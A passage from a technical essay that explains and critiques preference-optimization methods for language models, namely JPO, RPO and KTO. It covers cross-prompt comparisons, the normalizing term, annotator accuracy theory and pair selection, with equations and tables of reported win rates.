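One is noise. If a fraction e of all labels is wrong at random, including the labels that first sorted the answers into winners and losers, the expected share of reversals rises to

(1 + 8e − 8e²) / 6

This comes to 29 percent if one label in ten is wrong and 35 percent if one in six is. The second figure matches the human labels on summaries once ties are excluded. Two judges who each err one time in six would agree on 72 percent of pairs, slightly more than the human annotators did on same-prompt summaries. This comparison is rough because the annotators could also answer "equal" and real mistakes cluster on close pairs. Still, the disagreement that Bansal and colleagues measured is large enough to produce about as many reversals as they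 found.

Some prompts also get better answers than others. A model may write two good summaries of a short post about a noisy neighbour and two bad ones of a rambling post about an inheritance. If quality follows a bell curve and the averages for different prompts vary as much as the answers to one prompt do, the losing answer to one prompt beats the winning answer to another about 27 percent of the time, even without any noise. This share approaches one half as the differences between prompts grow, because the outcome then depends almost entirely on which prompt had the better answers.

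The prompt offset, a single number for each prompt, would produce exactly these reversals, so the reversals alone give no reason to believe in several dimensions.

### What would show several dimensions

A loop in a judge's preferences would be better evidence that the judge isn't using a single scale. Suppose a judge prefers the reply recommending a vet to the one recommending a bath because it is more informative, and prefers the bath reply to the one about kinds of chili because it is more direct. The judge then prefers the chili reply to the vet reply because the vet reply names fleas as the cause after the owner had ruled them out. No single scale can rank the three replies in a way that matches all three choices. The judge would have to repeat the pattern consistently, since noise also produces an occasional loop.

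The study's design rules out any loop of preferences that combines same-prompt and cross-prompt labels. Only one of the two answers to each prompt was used in the cross-prompt comparisons, so the other was compared only with the answer it was paired with.

A suitable test compares every item with every other, many times. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) did this with language models as judges. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, for example, or decided which of two people to sacrifice in a moral dilemma. The researchers repeated each comparison, varying the wording and the order in which the options appeared, so that they would not mistake an effect of phrasing for a preference. Several underlying orderings predicted the choices better than one did. Nobody appears to have run such a test on people's judgements of answers to different prompts.

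Even if the JPO dataset had been full of preference loops, they might have reflected the judge's biases and not several real criteria, because GPT-3.5-Turbo made nearly all the labels. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), GPT-4-Turbo produced more loops when the models it was comparing were close in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo produced more loops than GPT-4-Turbo throughout, and their number hardly depended on how close the models were. The paper's explanation is that GPT-3.5-Turbo often cannot tell the outputs apart by quality, so its biases determine its choices.

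Another approach is to ask judges to score each answer on each criterion and check whether the criteria's weights change when the prompts differ. The annotators' explanations hint that they might. For a post about a partner who never gives presents, one annotator rejected a summary because the other was more direct and easier to read. In the cross-prompt comparison, the rejected summary beat a winning summary of another post because it gave "a fuller picture of the author's internal feelings". The stated reason changed from ease of reading to completeness, but the four summaries can still be placed on one scale, so the example doesn't settle whether the weights changed.

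### The loss: treating the prompt as part of the text

To train on cross-prompt labels, a method must deal with the difference between log Z(x₁) and log Z(x₂), which DPO avoids. Bansal and colleagues do so by using the probability of the prompt as well as that of the response. A language model can supply both. The joint probability of a prompt and a response is

π(x, y) = π(x) · π(y|x)

and the JPO loss for one comparison is the DPO loss with joint probabilities in place of conditional ones:

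−log σ( β · log[ π(x_c, y_c) / π_ref(x_c, y_c) ] − β · log[ π(x_r, y_r) / π_ref(x_r, y_r) ] )

Here x_c and y_c are the prompt and answer in the chosen pair, and x_r and y_r are those in the rejected pair. If the two prompts are the same, their probabilities cancel and the loss reduces to the DPO loss. JPO can therefore train on same-prompt and different-prompt comparisons together.

Bansal and colleagues introduce the loss by analogy with DPO, but it also follows from a penalised goal, by the same steps as before. The usual goal, which *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (2024) sets out compactly, averages over prompts that come from outside, and the policy controls only the responses. Now let the policy choose the prompts too. It should maximize the average of

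r(x, y) − β · log[ π(x, y) / π_ref(x, y) ]

over pairs of prompt and response that it writes itself. The best policy has the familiar form:

π*(x, y) = π_ref(x, y) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z

The difference lies in Z, which is now the sum of π_ref(x, y) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all prompts and all responses. It is still impossible to compute, but it is one number for the whole problem. Solving for the reward gives

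r(x, y) = β · log[ π*(x, y) / π_ref(x, y) ] + β · log Z

and subtracting one reward from another removes Z even if the prompts differ.

The old normalising term has not disappeared. Adding up π*(x, y) over all responses to x gives the probability of the prompt itself:

π*(x) = π_ref(x) · Z(x) / Z

The policy thus raises the probability of prompts with a high Z(x), which it can answer well, and lowers the probability of the others. JPO stores Z(x), which DPO could neither compute nor learn, in the model's estimate of how likely someone is to write that prompt. Dividing π*(x, y) by π*(x) gives π*(y|x), the best way to answer a given prompt, which is the same as in DPO.

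Suppose that in the earlier example with prompts A and B, where β was 1, the reference model assigns the two prompts equal probability.

| Response | True reward | Probability given its prompt | DPO's implicit reward | Implicit reward with the prompt included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, better answer | 3 | 0.731 | 0.38 | 1.02 |
| A, worse answer | 2 | 0.269 | −0.62 | 0.02 |
| B, better answer | 0 | 0.731 | 0.38 | −1.98 |
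| B, worse answer | −1 | 0.269 | −0.62 | −2.98 |

Z(A) is 13.74 and Z(B) is 0.68, so the probability of prompt A rises from 0.5 to 13.74 / (13.74 + 0.68), or 0.953. The gap between A's worse answer and B's better one is now 2, the correct value, instead of the −1 given by DPO's implicit rewards. The probability of each answer given its prompt is the same as under DPO.

A user of this model would notice no difference. Users write their own prompts, so the answers they get don't depend on whether the model assigns a higher probability to prompt A than to prompt B. In the ideal case, cross-prompt labels make the implicit reward usable as an absolute score, up to one constant, but don't improve the responses.

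Any improvement in the responses must therefore come from differences between real training and the ideal. A network has limited data and uses the same weights for prompts and responses. When an answer wins a cross-prompt comparison, making its prompt more probable lowers the loss just as much as making the answer more probable given the prompt, so each training step will probably do some of the latter. The model then learns from the label that accurate, complete answers do better than vague ones, whatever the question.

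The same mechanism can also do harm, because the best available answer to a hard prompt will often lose to a mediocre answer to an easy one, and part of the resulting training step makes the losing answer less probable. These errors should cancel with enough comparisons. The researchers' ablations varied only the data and did not test the loss without the prompt probabilities, so they don't show how much those probabilities contribute.

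### Results on summaries and dialogues

The main experiments used Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning, the researchers trained it either with DPO on same-prompt labels or with JPO on those labels plus a similar number of cross-prompt ones. Excluding ties, the summaries had 7,200 same-prompt and 7,700 cross-prompt labels, and the dialogues had 9,400 and 8,500. GPT-3.5, rather than people, produced all these labels. β was 0.1, and the other settings were the same for both methods.

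A third method, KTO, learns from single answers marked as good or bad. The evaluation used ChatGPT to compare each model's responses to 500 new prompts with the responses people preferred in the original datasets. The win rates are averages over three training runs and three sampling temperatures, which control how random the model's output is.

| Training | Summaries | Dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 43.8% | 57.4% |
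| DPO | 67.7% | 71.7% |
| KTO | 71.4% | 71.5% |
| JPO | 72.9% | 75.0% |

JPO's win rate was 5.2 points higher than DPO's on summaries and 3.3 points higher on dialogues. When runs are paired by number, JPO did better in all six pairs, by 2.8 to 6.5 points. But win rates varied about as much between runs of the same method. On summaries, DPO ranged from 64.8 to 69.4 percent and JPO from 68.7 to 75.3, so the worst JPO run fell below the best DPO run. With 500 prompts, a single win rate near 70 percent also has a standard error of about 2 points.

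JPO's lead might come from having about twice as many labels as DPO. Bansal and colleagues checked this on the summaries by training JPO on a dataset the same size as DPO's, with half of the same-prompt labels replaced by cross-prompt ones. JPO reached 71.9 percent, still 4.2 points ahead of DPO.

JPO also did well on summaries with cross-prompt labels alone, reaching 71.7 percent with 9,000 comparisons. Two answers to the same prompt can be ranked indirectly through their results against answers to other prompts, but only one answer per prompt in this dataset had such results. The model must therefore have learned from the labels what good summaries have in common. Performance was 42.4 percent with 100 comparisons, and it changed by less than a point between 4,000 and 9,000.

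On dialogues, training on cross-prompt labels alone did worse than DPO. The first version of the paper by Bansal and colleagues gives it a win rate of 69 percent, against 71.7 for DPO, and the published version leaves this figure out. The contrast with summarization makes sense if cross-prompt labels are most informative when the prompts set the same task. A judge can apply one standard to summaries of two different posts, and what the model learns from the comparison applies to other posts. In dialogue, a comparison between a reply about hummingbirds and a reply about coffee beans may depend mainly on which question was easier.

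### Whether the cross-prompt judgements deserve the credit

KTO's result on summaries is the most direct reason for doubt. KTO came within 1.5 points of JPO, too small a difference to mean much here, without anyone comparing answers across prompts. Labels on single answers were therefore enough to get most of the improvement over DPO on that task. Bansal and colleagues observe that KTO implicitly compares responses to different prompts, which may be why it did well. If so, the benefit comes from relaxing the same-prompt pairing during training rather than from asking judges a new question. The dialogue results favour JPO more clearly, since KTO did no better than DPO there.

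GPT-3.5-Turbo, which the researchers also call ChatGPT, both supplied the training labels and decided the win rates. A method that learns GPT-3.5's preferences more thoroughly will therefore score higher whether or not people share them. DPO had the same advantage, so the comparison is not obviously unfair. But cross-prompt labels could be especially good at conveying a general bias, such as a preference for longer answers, because the bias applies to every prompt while the merits of an answer depend on the question. The main experiments did not correct for length, and no people compared the finished models. On cross-prompt summaries, GPT-3.5 had agreed with the human annotators only 60 percent of the time.

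In a further experiment, the JPO model beat the DPO model by 1.8 points on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions. The benchmark adjusts win rates for length, so longer answers don't explain the gain. However, nobody compared answers to different prompts in this experiment. The researchers took UltraFeedback, an existing dataset of 60,000 same-prompt comparisons, and paired the chosen answer to one prompt with the rejected answer to another, assuming that the chosen one would win.

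That assumption often fails. In the researchers' own annotation study, the winner lost or tied in nearly half of these comparisons. A gain from labels this unreliable can't be evidence that judgements across prompts contain useful information. The gain may come from the greater variety of pairs, or partly from tuning, because the researchers tried three learning rates for JPO but trained DPO with a published recipe.

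The cleanest evidence for JPO is the half-and-half experiment on summaries, where the amount of data was equal and GPT-3.5 actually compared answers across prompts. But it covers only one task, one small model and one automatic judge.

### Limits and later work

Some cross-prompt comparisons may have no sensible answer. Bansal and colleagues give the example of comparing a response to "how to cook fried rice?" with a response to "how to steal my neighbor's wifi?". A good answer to the first is helpful, while a good answer to the second is arguably a refusal. A judge has to weigh usefulness against harm, and judges may do this differently. The researchers suggest comparing only prompts that are similar enough. That would improve the labels but lose some of the information about level, because no comparisons would connect the rewards for recipes with the rewards for refusals.

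No other group appears to have repeated the annotation study, and no one seems to have trained a model on a large set of cross-prompt labels from people. The methods in the recent model reports described earlier all compare or score answers to the same prompt. Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5 are also far weaker than current models, so it is unclear whether the gains would hold with a better judge. Same-prompt pairs might also be more informative with a better judge.

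Later research has instead tried to fix the loss function while keeping same-prompt data. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) links the missing Z(x) to the problem described earlier, that DPO can make both judged answers less likely and unjudged ones more likely. It proposes encouraging the policy to keep the combined probability of the two judged answers constant. The chosen answer can then gain only the probability that the rejected one loses, and the total probability of the unjudged answers doesn't change.

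This addresses the part of the problem that affects responses, which JPO's ideal solution does not. But like QRPO, it does not recover the prompt offset.

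## Pairing answers across prompts without asking people

Joint Preference Optimization needs judges who compare answers to different prompts. Two other projects paired answers across prompts without asking people to make such comparisons. One reused the labels from same-prompt comparisons, and the other used a reward model instead. Both report better results than with same-prompt pairs alone.

### Every chosen answer against every rejected one

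People often learn by comparing a success with failures at related tasks as well as the same one. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) built a training method on this idea in *Relative Preference Optimization*. In their example, a model learning to explain photosynthesis could learn from a bad answer to that prompt and also from a bad answer to a prompt about why sunlight matters to plants.

The method, RPO, changes how training uses a batch, the small set of examples behind each training step. If a batch holds eight prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response, DPO makes eight comparisons. RPO sets each of the eight chosen responses against each of the eight rejected ones, which gives a matrix of 64 comparisons. The eight on the diagonal are DPO's, and the other 56 cross prompts. For chosen response i and rejected response j, RPO computes

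gap(i, j) = log[ π(chosen_i|x_i) / π_ref(chosen_i|x_i) ] − log[ π(rejected_j|x_j) / π_ref(rejected_j|x_j) ]

Each comparison also gets a weight that depends on how similar the two prompts are. A small language model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The distance d(i, j) between two embeddings is zero for identical prompts and about one for unrelated prompts. The weight is

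w(i, j) = exp(−d(i, j)/τ) / Σ_k exp(−d(i, k)/τ)

so the weights for each chosen response add up to one. A smaller τ (tau) concentrates the weight on similar prompts. The loss is the average over the whole matrix of

−log σ( w(i, j) · β · gap(i, j) )

RPO also works on unpaired data, where the chosen and rejected responses in a batch come from different prompts, so the matrix has no DPO comparisons on its diagonal.

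Comparisons with unrelated prompts can still get much of the total weight. In the main experiments on paired data, τ was 0.5, so a comparison with a completely unrelated prompt gets exp(−2), or 14 percent, of the weight of a same-prompt comparison. If the other seven prompts in a batch are unrelated to the first, the same-prompt comparison gets 51 percent of the total weight and the seven unrelated ones share 49 percent.

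The weight multiplies β inside the logistic function, so a weight below 1 also weakens the constraint that keeps the model close to the reference model. A weight of 0.51 reduces a β of 0.1 to about 0.05, which affects the comparison with DPO because DPO used the full 0.1.

### Two errors that partly cancel

The gap leaves out β · log Z(x_i) − β · log Z(x_j), the difference between the two prompts' normalising terms. Yin and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because similar prompts should have similar values of Z, while pairs of dissimilar prompts get little weight. They list the assumption that Z is constant as a limitation of the method and suggest that a neural network could estimate Z.

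But Z(x) measures how well the reference model can answer a prompt, while embeddings mostly measure what the prompt is about. "What is 12 × 12?" and "What is 4,817 × 3,962?" are close in meaning, but a small model will usually get the first right and the second wrong. And dissimilar prompts do get considerable weight, as the calculation above shows.

RPO also assumes that a response chosen for one prompt is better than a response rejected for another. In the JPO study, the chosen response won only about half of such comparisons. That study paired prompts at random, and nobody appears to have checked whether the assumption holds better for similar prompts. There is no obvious reason why it should. Answers to two questions about plants may be easier to compare than answers to a question about plants and one about tax, but the rejected answer to the first plant question can still be better than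 the chosen answer to the second.

Omitting Z makes these false labels less harmful. In the earlier example with two prompts, RPO would treat B's better answer, with a true reward of 0, as the winner over A's worse one, with a true reward of 2. That label is wrong for the true rewards, but RPO compares implicit rewards, and B's answer has the higher implicit reward (0.38 versus −0.62).

Because implicit rewards are relative to the prompt, RPO needs only the weaker assumption that a chosen response is better by its own prompt's standard than a rejected response is by its prompt's standard. This is still false when both answers to one prompt are unusually good or unusually bad for that prompt. If answers vary independently around their prompts' standards, the assumption fails 1 time in 6, by the same calculation as before.

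A false label also cannot push any response in the wrong direction. A chosen response appears in the matrix only as a winner and a rejected response only as a loser, so every comparison pushes them in the same direction as DPO would. The other prompts affect only the strength of the push. This could help where DPO makes both responses less probable, as it sometimes does. Suppose training has lowered the implicit reward of a chosen response to −5 and that of its rejected rival to −8. The chosen response leads by 3, so DPO nearly stops pushing. RPO also compares the chosen response with rejected responses to other prompts. If one of those has an implicit reward of −1, the chosen response trails it by 4, and RPO pushes the chosen response up strongly.

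None of this adds information about level, because the labels still come from same-prompt comparisons. RPO also does less than Yin and colleagues suggest when they say it treats a bad answer about sunlight as a bad answer to the photosynthesis question too. The loss includes the probability of that answer only given its own prompt, so training never directly makes it less likely as an answer about photosynthesis.

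### How well RPO worked

The experiments used the Anthropic dialogues and the OpenAI summaries. GPT-4 compared each model's responses to the chosen responses in the test data. All methods had the same amount of training data.

| Training | Dialogues, Llama 2 7B | Dialogues, Llama 2 13B | Dialogues, Mistral-7B | Summaries, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.7% | 63.3% | 72.3% | 48.8% |
| KTO | 67.8% | 71.5% | 61.1% | 39.5% |
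| RPO, unpaired data | 61.3% | 70.3% | 75.0% | 50.4% |
| RPO, paired data | 68.8% | 72.7% | 78.5% | 50.0% |

Each win rate comes from 256 prompts and has a standard error of about 3 points. On summaries, RPO beat DPO by only three or four summaries out of 256. On dialogues, RPO with paired data beat DPO by 5 to 9 points on all three models, which is less likely to be due to chance, but it beat KTO by only about a point on the two Llama models. The Mistral model trained on dialogues with RPO also scored 38.9 percent on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2, compared with 30.8 percent for DPO.

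The 6-point lead for Mistral on dialogues was measured at a sampling temperature of zero, at which the model always picks the most probable next word. The lead was only 1.8 points at a temperature of 0.3 and 2.7 points at 0.7, so the result is less solid than it looks.

Yin and colleagues also tried simpler weights on the same task. Weighting the whole matrix equally gave 68.4 percent, and giving same-prompt comparisons 80 percent of the weight gave 69.9, both below DPO's 72.3. They conclude that only related prompts make useful contrasts. But the 80 percent version gives unrelated prompts less weight than the similarity-based version, which scored 78.5. Few prompts in a batch of eight dialogues are likely to be closely related, so either those few comparisons are very valuable or something else explains part of the difference, which is little more than twice its standard error.

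A lower effective β is one possible explanation. DPO's win rate rose from 58.6 to 64.9 and then 72.3 percent as β fell from 0.8 to 0.5 and 0.1, and the researchers did not try DPO below 0.1. RPO's win rate rose from 71.5 percent with two examples per GPU to 78.5 percent with eight. The researchers attribute this to the richer set of comparisons, but a larger matrix also spreads the weight over more comparisons, which lowers the effective β further. However, equal weights should lower the effective β most, and they produced the worst results, which counts against this explanation.

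The choice of embedding mattered less. With three embedding models and three values of τ, Llama 2 7B scored between 65.2 and 68.8 percent, always above DPO. Including the responses in the embeddings raised Mistral's win rate on dialogues to 80.9 percent but lowered its AlpacaEval score from 38.9 to 35.5.

### Why labels across prompts might be more accurate

RPO assumes its cross-prompt labels instead of collecting them from people. Sun, Shen and Ton considered whether collecting them would be worthwhile. Their paper, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, proves that annotators can be expected to label cross-prompt pairs more accurately than same-prompt pairs, because the answers differ more in quality. How useful this result is depends on the theorem's assumptions.

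The theorem assumes that every answer has a true quality on a single scale, and that the qualities of a model's answers to one prompt follow a symmetric distribution with a single peak. The centre and spread of this distribution may vary from prompt to prompt, but its shape may not. The theorem also assumes that annotators pick the better answer with a probability that is one half when two answers are equally good and rises with the gap between them, more and more slowly. Under these assumptions, annotators are on average at least as accurate when comparing random answers to two random prompts as when comparing two random answers to one prompt.

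The proof starts with two prompts whose answers are equally spread but differ in average quality. The gaps between their answers have the same distribution as the gaps within one prompt, but shifted away from zero, so near-ties are rarer and accuracy is higher. Differences in spread also raise accuracy. If the answers to two prompts have standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the gaps within the prompts have standard deviations √2 · s₁ and √2 · s₂. The gaps across the prompts have standard deviation √(s₁² + s₂²), which is never less than the average of those two. Accuracy also rises more and more slowly as the gap grows, so a mix of very small and very large gaps gives lower accuracy than medium gaps throughout.

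For a bell curve, and annotators who follow the Bradley-Terry curve, the size of the effect is easy to calculate:

| Variance of the quality gap | Share of labels that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67.5% |
| 2 | 72.5% |
| 4 | 77.8% |
| 10 | 84.3% |

Suppose the quality gap between two answers to the same prompt has a variance of 1. If average answer quality varies across prompts as much as quality varies among answers to one prompt, the gap between answers to different prompts has a variance of 2, and accuracy rises from 67.5 to 72.5 percent. The paper gives the 67.5 percent figure for answers that each have a variance of 1, but by its own formula the gap then has a variance of 2, so accuracy would rise from 72.5 to 77.8 percent. The gain is about 5 points either way. There would be no gain if all prompts had the same average and spread of answer quality.

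The theorem uses the same accuracy curve for comparisons within a prompt and across prompts. If people find it harder to compare answers to different prompts, as their lower agreement in the JPO study suggests, the curve for those pairs should be flatter. In the example, the gain disappears once annotators become 29 percent less sensitive to a given gap, because this offsets the doubled variance.

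The extra accuracy of cross-prompt labels comes entirely from differences between prompts. Half of the variance across prompts comes from the prompts themselves, so a label may be correct merely because one prompt was easier. Training a language model requires information about which answers are good for their own prompts. In the example, a cross-prompt label favours the answer that stands higher relative to its prompt's average only about 65 percent of the time, compared with 67.5 percent for a same-prompt label.

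### Experiments with a simulated annotator

Sun and colleagues tested cross-prompt labels without human annotators. They used three open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, each with and without supervised fine-tuning, for six in all. These models answered about 42,000 prompts each from the helpful and harmless parts of the Anthropic data. An existing reward model, which the researchers call the golden reward model, scored the answers, and they treated its scores as the answers' true quality.

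The simulated annotator chose between two answers using the Bradley-Terry probabilities given by their golden scores, so it made most of its mistakes on close pairs. The main experiments used 40,000 of these labels, with pairs drawn either entirely from answers to the same prompt or entirely from answers to different prompts. The researchers trained small reward models on the labels. To test each one, they had the language model write 500 answers to each of roughly 2,300 new prompts, selected the answer to each prompt that the reward model scored highest, and looked up its golden score.

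Reward models trained on cross-prompt labels picked substantially better answers. The result was the same with prompts from two other datasets, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback.

Prompt offsets don't affect this test, since all 500 candidates answer the same prompt. The cross-prompt labels must have taught the reward models to rank answers within a prompt, even though each label is a slightly less reliable guide to that ranking. As with JPO, this is probably because the network uses the same weights for every prompt, so what it learns about good answers to one prompt carries over to others. The two answers in a cross-prompt pair also differ in more ways, so each pair gives more information about those weights.

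To find out when this helps most, the researchers scored ten answers to each prompt and built two artificial datasets. In one, each same-prompt pair consisted of the two middle-ranked answers. Reward models trained on these pairs often brought no improvement, and cross-prompt labels helped a great deal. In the other, each pair consisted of the best and worst answers. Cross-prompt labels added little here, though they did no obvious harm. Across the experiments, cross-prompt labels helped more when the average gap between two answers to the same prompt was smaller.

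In practice, building either dataset would require already having a good reward model. But the average gap between two randomly picked answers was close to the gap in the middle-ranked pairs. Ordinary datasets, with two samples from one model for each prompt, may therefore contain many pairs that are too similar for a model to learn much from.

### What a simulated annotator cannot show

The simulated annotator assigns each answer one number and adds noise. It applies the same criteria to every comparison, so any loops in its choices come from the noise. The experiments can show that cross-prompt labels teach a reward model this one scale more efficiently, but they could not have revealed further dimensions of preference, because the annotator's choices depend on no other scale.

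This weakens the argument that JPO's better results show it captures more of what people value. Sun and colleagues got a similar improvement from an annotator with a single dimension, so JPO's improvement may have the same ordinary cause.

The experiments also don't show how much of the gain would remain with human preferences, which the golden reward model may match poorly. In *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026), one reward model's labels agreed with the majority of human judges in 71.4 percent of cases. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) tested reward models separately on six dimensions of preference and found that they often have difficulty capturing more than one. The golden reward model also both supplied the labels and scored the results, so the experiments reward agreement with it, including with its quirks. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) guards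 against this problem by scoring responses with two separate reward models, of 8 and 70 billion parameters.

### Accurate labels and informative ones

Large gaps make labels more accurate, but the most accurate labels are often the least useful. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025), a later study by the same researchers, gives the example of a chess match between a world champion and a beginner. Everyone can predict the result, so we learn little from it about how good either player is.

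Statisticians measure the value of a comparison by its Fisher information, which shows how much it narrows the estimates of a model's weights. For a reward model that adds up weighted features, the information in one comparison is

(difference in features)² · p · (1 − p)

where p is the probability that the first answer wins. (With several features, the square becomes a matrix.) The first factor favours answers that differ a lot, and p · (1 − p) favours even contests. It is 0.25 when the two answers are equally good and only 0.045 when the reward gap is 3.

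With a single feature whose weight is 1, the difference in features equals the reward gap, so the two factors can be traded off directly. The information is 0.20 at a gap of 1, peaks at 0.44 at a gap of about 2.4, and drops to 0.09 at a gap of 6. At the peak, the better answer wins 92 percent of the time. Larger gaps are therefore better up to about 2.4, and two random answers to one prompt will often have a smaller gap than that. Beyond the peak, the better answer wins more often, but the comparison gives less information.

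Shen and colleagues used this measure to decide which pairs to label. Their preferred rule picks the set of pairs that most reduces the overall uncertainty about the weights. They compared eight selection rules on two datasets and three language models. Rules based on Fisher information performed best and most consistently, ahead of rules that pick the pairs with the most uncertain outcome or the largest predicted gap. They also found that allowing cross-prompt pairs made labelling significantly more efficient. This is the best evidence that such pairs are useful even when pairs are selected carefully, although it concerns reward models and not DPO.

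### Choosing better pairs within a prompt

If same-prompt pairs fall short because the answers are too alike, another remedy is to generate more answers and choose which two to compare. Generating text costs less than paying people to judge it. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, worked out how to choose the pairs for DPO.

They ask how far the trained policy will fall short of the best policy under the usual penalised reward. Their theorems show that with n labels this shortfall is proportional to

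(1/n) · trace( I · Σ⁻¹ )

up to constant factors, both as a guarantee for DPO and as a limit that no other method can beat. The matrix Σ describes how well the selected pairs cover the different directions in which the model's weights could change, and I describes how much each direction affects the policy's answers. (Where Σ has no ordinary inverse, the formula uses a generalised one.) Good pairs make Σ large where I is large. Both matrices depend on the best policy, which nobody knows in advance, so in practice the researchers calculate them from the reference model.

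The prompt offset does not affect the best policy, so learning it has no benefit under this criterion. Cross-prompt comparisons could still be worth the effort for the information they provide about shared weights, but Han and colleagues consider only pairs within a prompt.

In one experiment, the researchers trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews from 175 comparisons. They generated eight continuations for each prompt and used their criterion to choose which two to compare. The resulting models scored higher on sentiment than models trained on arbitrary pairs, at the same distance from the reference model. Choosing the 175 prompts out of 1,000 by the same criterion also helped. With the Anthropic data, they selected half or 60 percent of 160,800 existing pairs to train a model with 2.8 billion parameters. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, this model's responses beat the datasets' chosen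 responses more often than did those of a model trained on the same number of arbitrary pairs.

Comparing the answers that the reference model was most likely to write worked badly in simulations. Developers do something close to this when they sample two answers and have someone pick one. The gains reported for JPO, RPO and the experiments with simulated annotators were all relative to same-prompt pairs of roughly this kind. Apparently nobody has compared cross-prompt labels for DPO with well-chosen same-prompt pairs at equal cost, which would be a fairer test.

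*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that the quality of the chosen response limits what DPO can achieve. Once the two responses differ clearly, making the rejected one worse brings little further benefit. On this account, a wide gap helps mainly because the chosen response in such a pair tends to be good, so picking the best and worst of several answers is not enough on its own.

All these selection rules also assume a single scale of quality. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, select pairs for one user at a time. They show that, under simplifying assumptions, a DPO step at the start of training benefits a user in proportion to how much better that user considers one response than the other. A formal and a casual version of the same letter might make an excellent pair for a lawyer who insists on formality,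 but comparing them would teach the model nothing useful for someone who cares only whether the letter is correct.

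## Judging one answer at a time: KTO and the gap between ratings and rankings

JPO and RPO pair answers across prompts, while Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which came close to JPO on summaries, needs no pairs. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) train a model on single answers that someone has marked as good or bad, much as users do when they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down in a chat window.

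A rating of a single answer records how good the answer is on its own, which comparisons of answers to the same prompt leave out. Ratings and comparisons may also differ because people may weigh an answer's qualities differently when they see it next to another answer.

### How KTO trains on single answers

The method is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Their prospect theory holds that people measure an outcome against a reference point, become less sensitive as outcomes move away from it, and mind a loss more than an equal gain. KTO treats the implicit reward of an answer in a similar way. The loss for one answer is

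good answer: λ_D · [ 1 − σ( r̂ − z ) ]

bad answer: λ_U · [ 1 − σ( z − r̂ ) ]

where r̂ is the implicit reward, z is the reference point and σ is the logistic curve. The weights λ_D and λ_U can make bad answers count for more than good ones. Both are 1 by default, so ordinary KTO leaves out the aversion to losses.

In theory, z is β times the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model. Measuring this would require the policy to generate new text during training, so the researchers use a rough estimate. They match each prompt in a batch with an answer to a different prompt, average the log of the ratio of policy probability to reference probability over these mismatched pairs, and replace a negative average with zero. All the examples in the batch use the same estimate.

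Suppose that β is 0.1, the reference point z is 0.2 and a good answer about bicycle tyres has an implicit reward of 1.2. The answer is 1 point above z, so σ is 0.73 and the loss is 0.27. A bad answer about train tickets in the same batch also has an implicit reward of 1.2, and its loss is 0.73. Training pushes the tyre answer's log-probability up and the ticket answer's down, each with a strength of β · σ · (1 − σ), or about 0.02. Neither calculation uses a second answer to the same prompt. If the policy merely made all the text in the batch more probable, z would rise along with the implicit rewards, and the loss on the good answers would not improve.

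KTO pushes hardest on answers at the reference point and less on answers further from it in either direction. A good answer 3 points below the reference point gets less than a fifth of the maximum push, whereas DPO pushes hardest on the pairs it gets most wrong. Ethayarajh and colleagues think the weaker push protects KTO against mislabelled answers, but it may also make KTO learn too little from difficult examples with correct labels. They expect DPO to work better on comparisons with little noise and few contradictions.

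### What single labels add and lose

In the earlier example of scarce data, where the reference model gave each of two judged answers a probability of 0.01, the DPO loss was the same for two very different policies. KTO can tell them apart if people have marked both answers as good or both as bad. With β at 1 and the reference point held at zero, its average loss is:

| Labels | Policy giving 0.02 and 0.0074 | Policy giving 0.001 and 0.00037 |
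|---|---|---|
| Both good | 0.45 | 0.94 |
| Both bad | 0.55 | 0.06 |

The policy should keep writing both answers if they are good and move their probability to other answers if they are bad, but a comparison doesn't show which is the case.

But the labels don't rank the good answers against one another, or the bad ones. If a judge marks ten answers to a prompt and finds four good, the marks order only 24 of the 45 possible pairs, because each good answer ranks above each bad one. The missing rankings matter more as models improve and most of their answers deserve a good mark.

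Good and bad marks are stricter than comparisons in one respect and looser in another. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) describes a related method, Binary Classifier Optimization, which trains the implicit reward to classify answers as good or bad, and notes that the method's loss is an upper bound on DPO's. A policy that puts every good answer well above a threshold and every bad one well below it must also rank every good answer above every bad one. But a policy can rank two answers correctly with both on the same side of the threshold.

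### Where KTO's advantage comes from

Most of the experiments in the KTO paper could not test whether knowing an answer's level helps, because their labels came from existing comparisons. The researchers marked each chosen answer as good and each rejected one as bad, an assumption they call naive and made for simplicity. The labels therefore contained no more information about level than the comparisons did.

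Even so, KTO did well. The fine-tuned model behind Zephyr-Beta solved 53.5 percent of a set of school mathematics problems after further training with KTO, compared with 40 percent after DPO. When KTO used only one answer per prompt, and so half the data, the model solved 50 percent. On another dataset, a model trained with KTO on one answer per prompt had a win rate of 63.1 percent, compared with 60 percent for DPO, though each figure has a margin of error of nearly 4 points.

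KTO's higher mathematics score probably comes more from the shape of its loss than from dropping the pairs. When the researchers removed the shared reference point, the score fell from 53.5 to 49.5 percent. When they replaced KTO's curve with DPO's logarithmic one, which keeps making large updates for badly wrong examples, it fell to 42.5 percent, close to DPO's 40. Most of the gain thus seems to come from largely ignoring hard examples, which a method that uses pairs could also do.

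### Ratings and rankings of the same answers

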